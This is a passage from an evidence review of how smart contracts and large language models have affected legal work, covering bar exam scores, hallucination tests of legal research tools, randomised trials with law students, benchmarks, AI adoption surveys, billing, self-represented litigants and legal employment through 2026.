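This growth has given lawyers work. After the DAO theft, the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated the fund and warned in 2017 that sales of such tokens could fall under securities law, so sellers needed advice on whether theirs did. The European Union began to regulate stablecoin issuers in 2024. The US GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to back their coins fully with safe assets and told regulators to write detailed rules. A UK act of December 2025, which followed from the Law Commission's work, confirmed that digital assets can be property even if they fit neither of the traditional legal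 categories. No official count separates lawyers who do this work from others, so its effect on employment is unknown.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockgeeks, 2016 | Smart contracts will replace lawyers | None | Jobs | US legal employment was close to a record in April 2026 | Failed |
| CableLabs, 2016 | Smart contracts may bring a future with fewer lawyers closer | None | Jobs | The same | Cannot be scored: "may" rules nothing out |
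| Ross, 2017 | Smart contracts will not replace lawyers in any substantive way | None | Jobs | The same | Held |
| Craig, 2017 | Blockchain will transform the business of law | None | Use in legal practice and task change | A few pilots and a document registration service | Failed |
| Beauchamp-Tremblay, 2018 | Blockchain will not put lawyers out of business | "The next few years" | Jobs | US lawyers' payroll jobs grew between 2017 and 2022 | Held |
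| Thomas, 2018 | Smart contracts become widely accepted, above all in finance | None | Use in finance and commerce | About $300 billion in stablecoins; little sign of use in ordinary commercial contracts | Held in part |
| ASX, by 2022 | A distributed ledger replaces CHESS | April 2023 | Use in finance | Work stopped in November 2022; the replacement does not use blockchain | Failed |

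## Large language models: how well they do legal tasks

Specialists had to prepare expert systems, predictive coding and ROSS for each new job, but a large language model (LLM) needs only a request in ordinary language.

Developers train an LLM to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text, adjusting billions of internal values to improve its predictions. They then train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and ratings of answers. When a lawyer types a request, the model calculates which word or part of a word is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Newer *reasoning models* first write out intermediate steps, which lets them plan and correct mistakes before they answer.

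The same model can therefore read a lease, suggest arguments about it and draft the letter to the landlord, tasks that used to take separate products. In *AI in the law*, an optimistic article in the Michigan Bar Journal, Hoque names Kira and Luminance among the most sophisticated tools that lawyers adopted in the previous decade. Both used older machine learning, and Hoque thinks their makers must now build in LLMs or risk becoming obsolete.

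LLMs also make a new kind of mistake by citing cases that do not exist. Lexis searches could miss relevant cases, but they returned only real ones. An LLM generates citations the same way it generates other text, so it may produce plausible party names, a volume number and a page for a decision that no court made. These errors, called *hallucinations*, are easy to overlook because the surrounding prose is as fluent as usual.

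### The bar exam

In 2011 IBM's general counsel was "pretty sure" that Watson would do well in the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. An LLM had done so by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which combines multiple-choice questions with essays and short drafting exercises.

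Eric Martínez disputed the top-10% ranking in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023). That figure matched a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays. GPT-4's score was still high enough for a licence, but it did worst on the essays, the part of the exam most like legal work.

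Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, doubted that lawyers could learn much from any bar exam percentile. The questions, or very similar ones, may have been in a model's training text. They cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy programming problems published before its training data ended and none of ten recent ones. Outsiders could not rule out a similar overlap with bar exam questions, because OpenAI kept the training data secret. The exam also rewards knowledge of legal subjects, which LLMs are good at, and barely tests practical skills.

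### Giving the model real sources

GPT-4 took the exam from memory, but lawyers need to know where an answer comes from. Most legal research products therefore use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches for relevant documents and the model uses them to write its answer.

1. Software converts the lawyer's question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It compares this list with stored lists for the passages in a database of cases and statutes, and picks the closest matches.
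3. It gives those passages to the LLM together with the question.
4. The LLM writes an answer based on the passages and links to them.

Legal database companies advertised the method as nearly eliminating hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and in February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims on 202 legal questions in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it.

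The three legal research products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, but still in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller library, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

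When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI named a real decision by a different judge. Magesh and colleagues think the search probably matched the invented name to the word "judge" and to the plaintiff, William Luther. Similar wording is a poor guide to legal authority, which depends on which court decided a case, when, and whether a later court overruled it. Lexis+ AI also applied an abortion standard that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, because it relied on a valid case that described the old standard. A link to a real case can make such an error harder to catch, since the reader has to read and understand the case to notice it.

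These percentages overstate the errors in everyday use, because the researchers included many deliberately tricky questions, 22 of them based on a false premise. The percentages are also old, since the tests ended in April 2024 and LexisNexis released a new version of its product soon afterwards.

Retrieval has not solved the problem even when the lawyer picks the sources. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes an exploratory test by New Jersey's public defender office, in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. Although it had relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems. These included incomplete answers and missed legal nuances as well as false statements, so the figure isn't comparable with the Stanford rates.

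### Trials with law students

Researchers use randomised trials to find out whether AI helps the person using it, because tests of the software alone do not show this. They randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI.

Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, gave law school exams to students with and without GPT-4. It helped with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave students realistic legal tasks, and graders marked the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently, with the weakest students gaining most.

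The benefit of AI also depended on the kind of help it gave. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students worked with legal complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. AI highlighting of the text cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made no difference.

Tests of newer tools showed clear gains in quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial first released as a working paper in March 2025, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave 127 students six assignments to do without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that retrieves sources. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), both tools improved the work on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent. On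 five of the six, o1-preview saved 12% to 28% of the time and Vincent saved 14% to 37%. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with three for Vincent. Neither tool improved the one assignment from business practice, a non-disclosure agreement.

Remus and Levy assumed in 2017 that software would cut the time lawyers spend on legal writing by 5%. The students saved several times that share on tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter, though experienced litigators might not. The published paper also reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, which are larger because they combine speed with quality. Only the time savings are directly relevant to how many hours a firm could bill.

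In April 2026 Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues published a test of the common fear that AI weakens lawyers' reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft, describes the design. About 100 students each played an associate who had 75 minutes to summarise an unfamiliar property rule from five sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the summary and the other did not. Everyone then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the rule to a client's facts, and finally used Gemini to revise it.

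The AI group's summaries were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The group also wrote better second memos without AI, contrary to the professors' prediction. In the final revision, Gemini tended to improve weak memos but made some strong ones worse.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that the group without AI had too little time to absorb the sources. Schwarcz replied that the packet was under 5,000 words and that this group used about 70 of the 75 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit suggests that many students were short of time. The AI group averaged 61 minutes, according to the commenter, so part of AI's advantage may have been that it left students more time to read. Schwarcz also argued, reasonably, that lawyers often work to tight deadlines. A single session cannot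 show how years of relying on AI would affect a lawyer's skills.

The most practical test concerns default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases, and court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had granted. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and in 10% the creditor had asked for too much.

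They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the model picks out quotations from the case file, and ordinary software searches the original file for them and discards any it can't find. The model then makes a recommendation based on the remaining quotations. This prevents invented quotations, but the model can still draw wrong conclusions from real ones.

In the trial, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each. Students using the assistant were right about 94% of the time, against 88% for those without it, and took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. Students using it were more accurate than the assistant alone on six, but by no more than three percentage points. Human review therefore added a little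 accuracy, but most of the gain came from the software.

Evidence from practising lawyers is more limited. Ashurst, a large London firm, ran its own early five-month trial of generative AI and reported that it halved drafting time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says*. Firms that publish such results also want clients to see them as innovative.

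### Software against lawyers

The American testing company Vals AI has compared legal products with lawyers. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) says that its first report, in February 2025, covered products from four vendors on seven tasks. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that lawyers did best at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the US database of company filings. The software did better on easy cases and worse on complex reasoning.

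Vals AI's *VLAIR* report of October 2025 covered legal research. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions, and lawyers from another firm answered them without generative AI. Graders did not know who had written each answer. Accuracy counted for half of each score, sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The lawyers scored 69%, while three legal products and ChatGPT each scored between 74% and 78%.

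ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist products, but its sources were weaker. The lawyers did better than the software on four of the ten question types, especially where the answer depended on context or judgement. They also wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their scores for completeness. Vals AI allowed no follow-up questions, so the test was more like an exam than everyday legal work.

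A more serious weakness is that vendors could withdraw their products before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published scores probably overstate how well products on the market perform overall. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

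All these trials and comparisons used models that developers have since replaced. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* gives more recent scores on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. On 1 October 2026 Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.5% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.3%. These differences are too small to help a lawyer decide which model to buy. The tasks have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on them.

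Immigration Bench is a harder and more informative test, with 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law that Vals AI keeps private. On 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led the public models with 75.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.1% and Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 71.2%, according to Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology*. Fable 5.1 cost its user about $2 and took seven minutes per question.

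EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reported in November that 23 models tested on civil legal problems did much worse at referring users to local services than at explaining the law. They met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referrals. A tenant facing eviction may need the name of an open legal aid office more than an explanation of the statute.

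### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Other lawyers have faced more serious consequences. Midwest Frontier AI mentions a Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern and was temporarily suspended, and a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing.

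Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known public database of court decisions about filings containing material invented by AI. In October 2025 Vals AI put the number of reported cases worldwide at over 370 and attributed them to practitioners. But Charlotin's database also covers people who represented themselves, who have no professional duty to know how to check a citation.

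A running total like this can only rise, whatever happens to the error rate. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 200 cite an invented case. If they file 100,000 the next year and 1,000 cite one, the yearly count is five times higher, but the rate has fallen from 2% to 1%. Nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted, because most lawyers don't have to disclose it. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they now catch more of them.

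The count also misses some errors. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but noticing that a real case does not support the argument requires reading it. Better retrieval may therefore reduce the counted errors faster than the uncounted ones. Each counted error also involves two failures, because the model gave a wrong answer and a person filed it without checking.

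### Which answers can anyone check?

Kapoor and colleagues divide legal tasks into three groups: those that involve processing information, those that need creativity, reasoning or judgement, and those that involve predicting the future. They ask whether a task has a clear correct answer and whether the software has all the relevant information. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law meets both conditions. Court filings have no single correct version, because good lawyers would write the same filing in different ways. Someone predicting a judgment lacks much of the information that will decide it.

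"Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence for Legal Applications" concludes that the tasks that would change the profession most are the hardest to evaluate, so claims about them are the most likely to be exaggerated. It cites a review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions, which found that only 12 did so. Many of the others gave the software text from the final judgment, which revealed the result.

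This argument is about evidence, not about which tasks software will master first. The two are connected because developers train reasoning models partly on problems whose answers a computer can mark, so models are likely to improve at such tasks sooner.

People often evaluate judgement without a single right answer, as when law professors grade essays or partners correct drafts. In the 2025 trial, graders found that o1-preview deepened students' legal analysis in three of the six assignments, so tasks that require judgement can be evaluated, though it takes a lot of work. Information processing does not always have clear right answers either. The professional teams that re-read documents from the Verizon merger review often disagreed about which ones were relevant.

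Kapoor and colleagues can accept much of this, because the later trials matched their recommendation that legal experts test AI on realistic work. But the graders judged only the documents. A letter can earn a high mark and still fail to persuade its recipient, and none of these trials measured whether the letters were persuasive in practice.

Kapoor and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 relied on shallow reasoning and memorised examples. Newer models have weakened this part of their case too, since memorisation is unlikely to explain a score of 75% on Immigration Bench, which is private. But better reasoning does not supply missing facts, so predicting a judge's decision remains hard for the reason they gave.

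The remaining difficulty is that someone has to check the answer. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue that lawyers often don't understand AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues well enough to evaluate them, and that juniors find it hardest. They offer this as one reason why legal practice has changed little. The Minnesota students seemed to understand an unfamiliar rule better after using AI, but they had five short sources in front of them, and a lawyer who asks an open question about an unfamiliar field has no such set of sources to check the answer against.

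| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-4 scores around the top 10% in a simulated bar exam | None | Capability | About the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, by Martínez's estimate | Held in part |
| LexisNexis, 2023 | Its AI provides hallucination-free linked citations | None | Capability | Links led to real documents, but Magesh and colleagues found some that did not support the answer | Held in part |
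| Thomson Reuters executive, 2024 | Retrieval reduces Westlaw's hallucinations to nearly zero | None | Capability | About a third of answers in the 2024 test | Failed |
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | For legal experts, generative AI is an evolution in information processing, not a revolution | None | Task change | 17.7% of e-discovery survey respondents used it in most or all cases in the 2026 edition | Held to early 2026 |
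| Hoque, undated | AI will never fully reproduce a lawyer's judgement | None | Capability | No agreed test of judgement | Cannot be scored |

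## Large language models: use, prices and jobs since 2022

By 2026 most lawyers in Britain and the United States had used generative AI at work, but far fewer worked at firms that had made it part of ordinary practice. Since 2022 the largest firms' prices have risen, and US legal employment has reached a record high.

### What the adoption surveys measure

In mid-2026 LexisNexis surveyed 543 legal professionals in the UK and reported in *Scaling up* that adoption of generative AI had reached 94%. In November the American rankings company Best Lawyers reported that 28% of US firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier (summarised in Blake 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). The two figures are compatible because a lawyer who has used a chatbot once to shorten an email could fairly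 count as having adopted AI, while full implementation requires a firm to use the tools in several practice areas.

Other surveys fall between these two. Clio, which sells software for running law offices, counted people who use AI "in some capacity" in *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026* (2026). Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) covers lawyers employed by companies. The payments and software company 8am asked people about both themselves and their firms (LawNext, *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year*, 2026). SurePoint, another software company, asked mid-sized firms whether they had formally adopted AI (LawNext, *Legal Industry Reaches AI Tipping Point*, 2026).

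| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, 2026 | 543 UK legal professionals | Adoption | 94% |
| Clio, 2026 | Over 500 legal professionals, UK and Ireland | Any use | Nearly 90% |
| Everlaw, 2026 | 300 US in-house legal professionals | Team uses it for legal work | 86% |
| 8am, 2026 | Over 1,300 legal professionals | Respondent uses it for work | Nearly 70% |
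| SurePoint, 2025 | Mid-sized firms | Firm has formally adopted it | 63% |
| 8am, 2026 | The same people as above | Firm has general-purpose AI tools | 46% |
| Everlaw, 2026 | The same people as above | Team uses it extensively | 37% |
| 8am, 2026 | The same people as above | Firm has AI tools made for law | 34% |
| Best Lawyers, 2026 | US firms with 20 or more lawyers | Full rollout in several practice areas | 28% |

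The 8am results show most clearly how much the question affects the reported rate of AI use. Nearly 70% of respondents said they used AI themselves, while 46% said their firms did. Because the same people answered both questions, neither the sponsor nor the choice of respondents can explain the gap.

Survey results also depend on who runs the survey and who answers it. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell AI to lawyers, and people who answer a software company's questionnaire are probably keener on software than those who ignore it. The publisher also chooses the headline. *Law Firm AI ROI*, on the Best Law Firms site, reported that 70% of nearly 5,000 firms in the previous year's survey were exploring generative AI or running pilots. The 11% figure for full rollout comes from the same survey. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*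 (2026) has the highest figure, with all 40 large firms saying they had used legal AI tools in 2025. But those firms had chosen to describe their technology, and a firm can buy a tool that few of its lawyers use.

NALP, an American association that tracks law graduates' careers and does not sell software, found that many members of the Class of 2022 rarely used the AI tools available to them (So, 2026, *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI*). By contrast, 15% of lawyers at large commercial firms told LexisNexis that they depend completely on AI to do their work, according to LawFuel's *Legal AI* (2026).

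Changes within one survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, because much the same bias affects every year. The share of respondents reporting any use in Everlaw's survey rose from 23% in 2024 to 52% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. Among firms with 150 or more lawyers, full rollout rose from 23% to 56% in a year. Predictive coding spread far more slowly, partly because a chatbot needs no training documents or court approval, and an individual lawyer can use one without a purchase order.

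Companies that sell legal AI have logs of how often lawyers use their tools and for what, but outsiders seldom see these logs. Revenue is the next best measure. Harvey, the best-known start-up in the field, announced in August 2025 that its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million. That is fast growth for a company founded in 2022, but it is less than 0.1% of the combined annual revenue of the hundred largest US law firms.

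### Hours and rates

If AI saves time, one might expect billed hours to fall. Among 8am's respondents who use AI themselves, 38% reported saving one to five hours a week, 14% six to ten, 5% eleven to fifteen and 4% sixteen or more. The midpoints of these ranges give an average saving of about three and a half hours a week, or 9% of a 40-hour week. Respondents estimated these savings themselves, and nobody checked them against time records.

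Billed hours did not fall in 2025, according to figures collected in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026). Hours rose by 0.1% at the 50 of the hundred largest US firms that supply data to Thomson Reuters, while the rates charged by firms in that top group rose by about 9%. The hundred largest firms reported 13% more revenue. Hours and rates account for only about 9.4 points of that, partly because the revenue figure includes fixed fees and offices abroad. Midsize firms charge less, and their hours grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. All three authors work for micro1, which publishes tests of legal AI, but these figures come from other organisations.

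Zhang and colleagues offer a model in which the most expensive firms' prices rise because software helps competitors do legal work better and more cheaply, even though clients choose sensibly. Suppose a firm bills 500 hours of routine work at $800 and 500 hours of critical work at $1,200, an average of $1,000. Its clients move 200 of the routine hours to a cheaper firm that uses AI well. The expensive firm now averages $1,050 an hour, although no client is paying more for anything. The remaining clients are also those who care least about price, so the firm can safely raise its rates as well.

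The explanation fits the pattern of 2025, but so do others. Clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before ChatGPT, and trade disputes and new regulation made lawyers scarce in 2025. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have separated these causes. One of their checks counts against a large effect from AI so far. If AI were replacing lawyers' hours, the practice areas where it performs best should have lost the most work after 2022. Models do well in patent and tax work, but most of the fall in hours there came before 2022. Litigation and employment law grew. With only eight practice areas to compare, the check could easily miss a small effect.

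Evidence of savings is easier to find for single tasks. In a write-up of the Best Lawyers rankings, a quarter of the firms that use generative AI and answered the question reported fewer billable hours on some tasks. In a Thomson Reuters survey of 62 countries, published in June 2026, 78% of corporate clients rated quality gains from AI as very important or essential, but only 6% said that most of their law firms delivered them. Blake reports both findings.

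Billing methods have hardly changed in the United States. Nearly a third of those SurePoint surveyed expected AI to reshape how they bill, but none had yet made the change. *Clio Report*, an unsigned web summary of Clio's 2026 American figures, states that 86% of solo practices have not adjusted their prices. In Britain and Ireland, by contrast, Clio found that fixed fees had become the dominant way of charging, according to New Law Journal's *Small firms 'most agile' in AI adoption* (2026). But Clio's customers are mostly small and medium-sized firms, and British solicitors were quoting fixed prices for house sales and simple wills long before 2022.

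### Will AI make legal services cheaper?

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives the most developed argument that AI will not lower the price of legal services, at least without reform. Justin Curl was then a Harvard law student, and Kapoor and Narayanan are the computer scientists who had earlier questioned what bar exam scores prove. The argument depends on distinguishing *outputs*, such as briefs and contracts, from *outcomes*, such as a settled dispute or a completed sale. AI makes outputs cheaper, but clients pay for outcomes, and the paper gives three reasons why the saving may never reach them.

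Regulation could limit the use of AI in legal help. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the claims are weak. New York has a tick-box form for responding, but it asks about legal doctrines that few defendants have heard of. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help people fill it in. Because this might break New York's unauthorised practice rules, Upsolve asked a court to declare that the First Amendment's free speech protections covered the help. A federal judge agreed, but an appeals court set the ruling aside because the judge had applied the wrong First Amendment test. A company offering an AI tool for the same purpose would face the same uncertainty.

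Their second reason is escalation. Suppose each side in a lawsuit pays for 100 hours of work on motions, and AI halves the time a motion takes. If both sides then file twice as many motions, each still pays for 100 hours and neither is more likely to win. Curl and colleagues think this happened in discovery, where digital search made reading documents cheaper, but lawyers demanded and handed over far more of them. Very large American companies reported that their average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Contracts also got longer, with merger agreements going from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016.

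The third is human review. If software drafts fifty clauses in a few seconds, someone at the company still has to understand them before signing. Judges would also have to decide any extra cases that AI brings, and Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the law professor Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five.

The discovery example is limited evidence and does not support firm claims about cause, as Curl and colleagues acknowledge. The company figures stop in 2008, four years before any American court approved predictive coding, so they cover the growth of email but not the software later used to sort it. They are also totals per company, which rise if a company faces more lawsuits even when each costs the same. The law professor John Coates, whom Curl and colleagues cite, thinks the extra pages in merger agreements are a useful response to new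 legal risks.

Escalation also requires both sides to be able to fight. A reader of the authors' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, questioned their conclusion that richer opponents would cancel out whatever consumers gain. Debt collection is the clearest case for this reader. A defendant who replies to a lawsuit avoids losing automatically, which is different from joining an arms race. The collector may answer with a longer brief, but it must still prove the debt.

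Curl and colleagues concede that estate planning involves no opponent, that both sides can gain from a contract negotiation, and that small firms lose most of their day to work that is not law. In a 2017 study by Clio, lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work in an eight-hour day and collected payment for 1.6. At $260 an hour, that is $416 a day. A lawyer who used AI to find clients, send bills and chase payments, and so collected for 3.2 hours, could charge $130 an hour and earn the same. That saving would not depend on AI being good at law, though the lawyer would need enough clients to fill the extra hours.

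The argument is therefore strongest for lawsuits between large companies and weakest for people who now have no lawyer. Rising hourly rates are consistent with the argument but do not test it, because a client's total bill could still fall if the case took half the hours at a higher rate. A test would compare clients' total bills for similar disputes that ended before and after their lawyers began to use AI, but no such comparison exists.

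### People who sue without a lawyer

Regulation has not kept ordinary people from using general-purpose chatbots, and the clearest measured change since 2022 is in the number who go to court without a lawyer (*pro se*). Excluding prisoners, between 9.5% and 12.1% of federal civil cases had a self-represented party each year from 2005 to 2022. The share was 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Self-represented people filed about 23,000 new federal suits a year before ChatGPT and 41,490 in 2025. They had filed another 29,323 by May 2026, ahead of the previous year's pace, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

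To test whether something in the courts had caused the rise, Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts. A change in filing fees or a backlog would affect both groups, but few prisoners can use a chatbot. By 2025 the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to the share for prisoners' cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because about 90% of them already represent themselves, so their share has little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues also measured the change in odds, which reduces this problem, and still found a large increase in 2025.

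The rise is greatest where the main obstacle is writing a complaint. Self-represented plaintiffs rose from 26% to 38% of civil rights cases, but their share of intellectual property cases barely changed. In California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form and lawyers generally may not appear, the number of filings did not rise.

Two studies looked for AI-generated text in the complaints. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran detection software on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, and wrongly flagged one of the 800 written before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used a different method on civil rights and similar cases and attributed about 14% of freely drafted complaints since ChatGPT to AI.

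Neither figure is large enough to explain the whole surge. The 2025 total exceeded the old average by about 18,500 suits, or 45% of that year's filings. Either the detectors miss most AI writing, or many people ask a chatbot for advice and then write the complaint themselves, or something else is also leading people to sue.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the increase has other causes. One is household debt, which had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, since people who cannot pay a credit card bill cannot pay a lawyer. Another is that federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination cut back sharply in 2025, the year of the biggest jump. The large rise in civil rights cases supports the second point, but the cutbacks cannot explain the increase in the 2024 fiscal year, which ended before the change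 of government. The debt argument fits the past less well, since the share in Zhang and colleagues' districts stayed within its narrow band through the 2008 financial crisis. Shah and Levy claim only that the figures are hard to explain without AI playing some part, and that seems right.

The new plaintiffs have not obviously done better. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints flagged as AI-written cited more law and came more often from first-time filers. They were dismissed 61.1% of the time, against 53.6% for the others, and won no more often. AI may have produced worse complaints, or it may have helped people file weak claims they would once have dropped, but the data can't show which. Either way, courts have more to read, since Shah and Levy found that the volume of filings and orders per court from the first 180 days of self-represented cases had risen by 158% by mid-2025.

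State courts hear most American cases and are harder to measure. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection cases, filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026. Lawyers filed some of these suits. In Australia, the Federal Court assigned judges 861 cases brought by self-represented people in the year to mid-2026, up from 477, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures do not link the rise to AI.

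### Jobs and graduate hiring

Most of the new self-represented plaintiffs do not seem to be former clients of lawyers. In the districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, cases with lawyers on both sides also rose 21% between 2022 and 2025, although they remained 3% below their 2019 level. Cohen-Sasson likewise found no clear sign that lawyers had lost work to chatbots. After inflation, American households spent 12% more on legal services in 2025 than the 2010s trend would predict, but most of that gain dates from 2021.

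Legal employment grew too. The US legal sector added 2,400 jobs in October 2026, bringing employment to a record, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 5% more lawyers, including the self-employed, in 2024 than in 2022, and about 6% more paralegals. AI has not visibly moved legal work in-house. In-house lawyers made up 28.7% of lawyers employed in the private sector in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Zhang and colleagues also found no tendency for industries that use more AI to hire more in-house lawyers. As with predictive coding, none of this shows how many people firms would have hired without the software.

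Language models are best at junior work, so any effect on jobs is most likely to appear among new graduates. The Class of 2025 had the second-highest employment rate that NALP has recorded, but the largest firms hired fewer graduates for the second year in a row, as Karpmyr (2026) reports in *USA:s juristmarknad fortsatt stark*. Those firms were still the biggest employers of new graduates, and the federal government cut its hiring sharply, according to Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires*. AI is an unlikely cause of the drop at the largest firms, because large American firms choose most of their new lawyers about two years before they start work. The drop therefore mostly reflects decisions made in 2023, when few firms had gone beyond piloting AI. Any effect of the much better models of 2026 would show up in the classes of 2027 and 2028.

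Broader studies of young workers provide little evidence about associates. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, whom Shah and Levy cite on the risk of displacement, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI. Americans rarely qualify as lawyers before 25, so legal workers of that age are mainly paralegals and assistants.

Some firms have named AI when cutting jobs. In November 2025 Clifford Chance, one of the largest London firms, said it would cut about 10% of its business services staff there, roughly 50 people in departments such as finance and human resources. It listed greater use of AI and moving work to cheaper offices among its reasons. An announcement like this is evidence of how a firm wants to be seen, and blaming AI sounds more modern than blaming costs. The cuts also fell on support staff, as they did when lawyers began using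 desktop computers.

In November 2026 the e-discovery company Relativity published a survey titled *Most Legal Professionals Say AI Has Not Yet Changed Hiring* (2026), but a week later So (2026) covered the same study in *AI has boosted recruitment in legal professions worldwide*. Both headlines can be true if most respondents saw no change and, among the rest, more saw hiring rise than fall.

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Level | Best measure | Verdict, December 2026 |
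|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly a third of those SurePoint surveyed, 2025 | AI will reshape how firms bill | None | Prices | None had changed by the time of the survey; about 90% of US legal spending is hourly | Cannot be scored yet |
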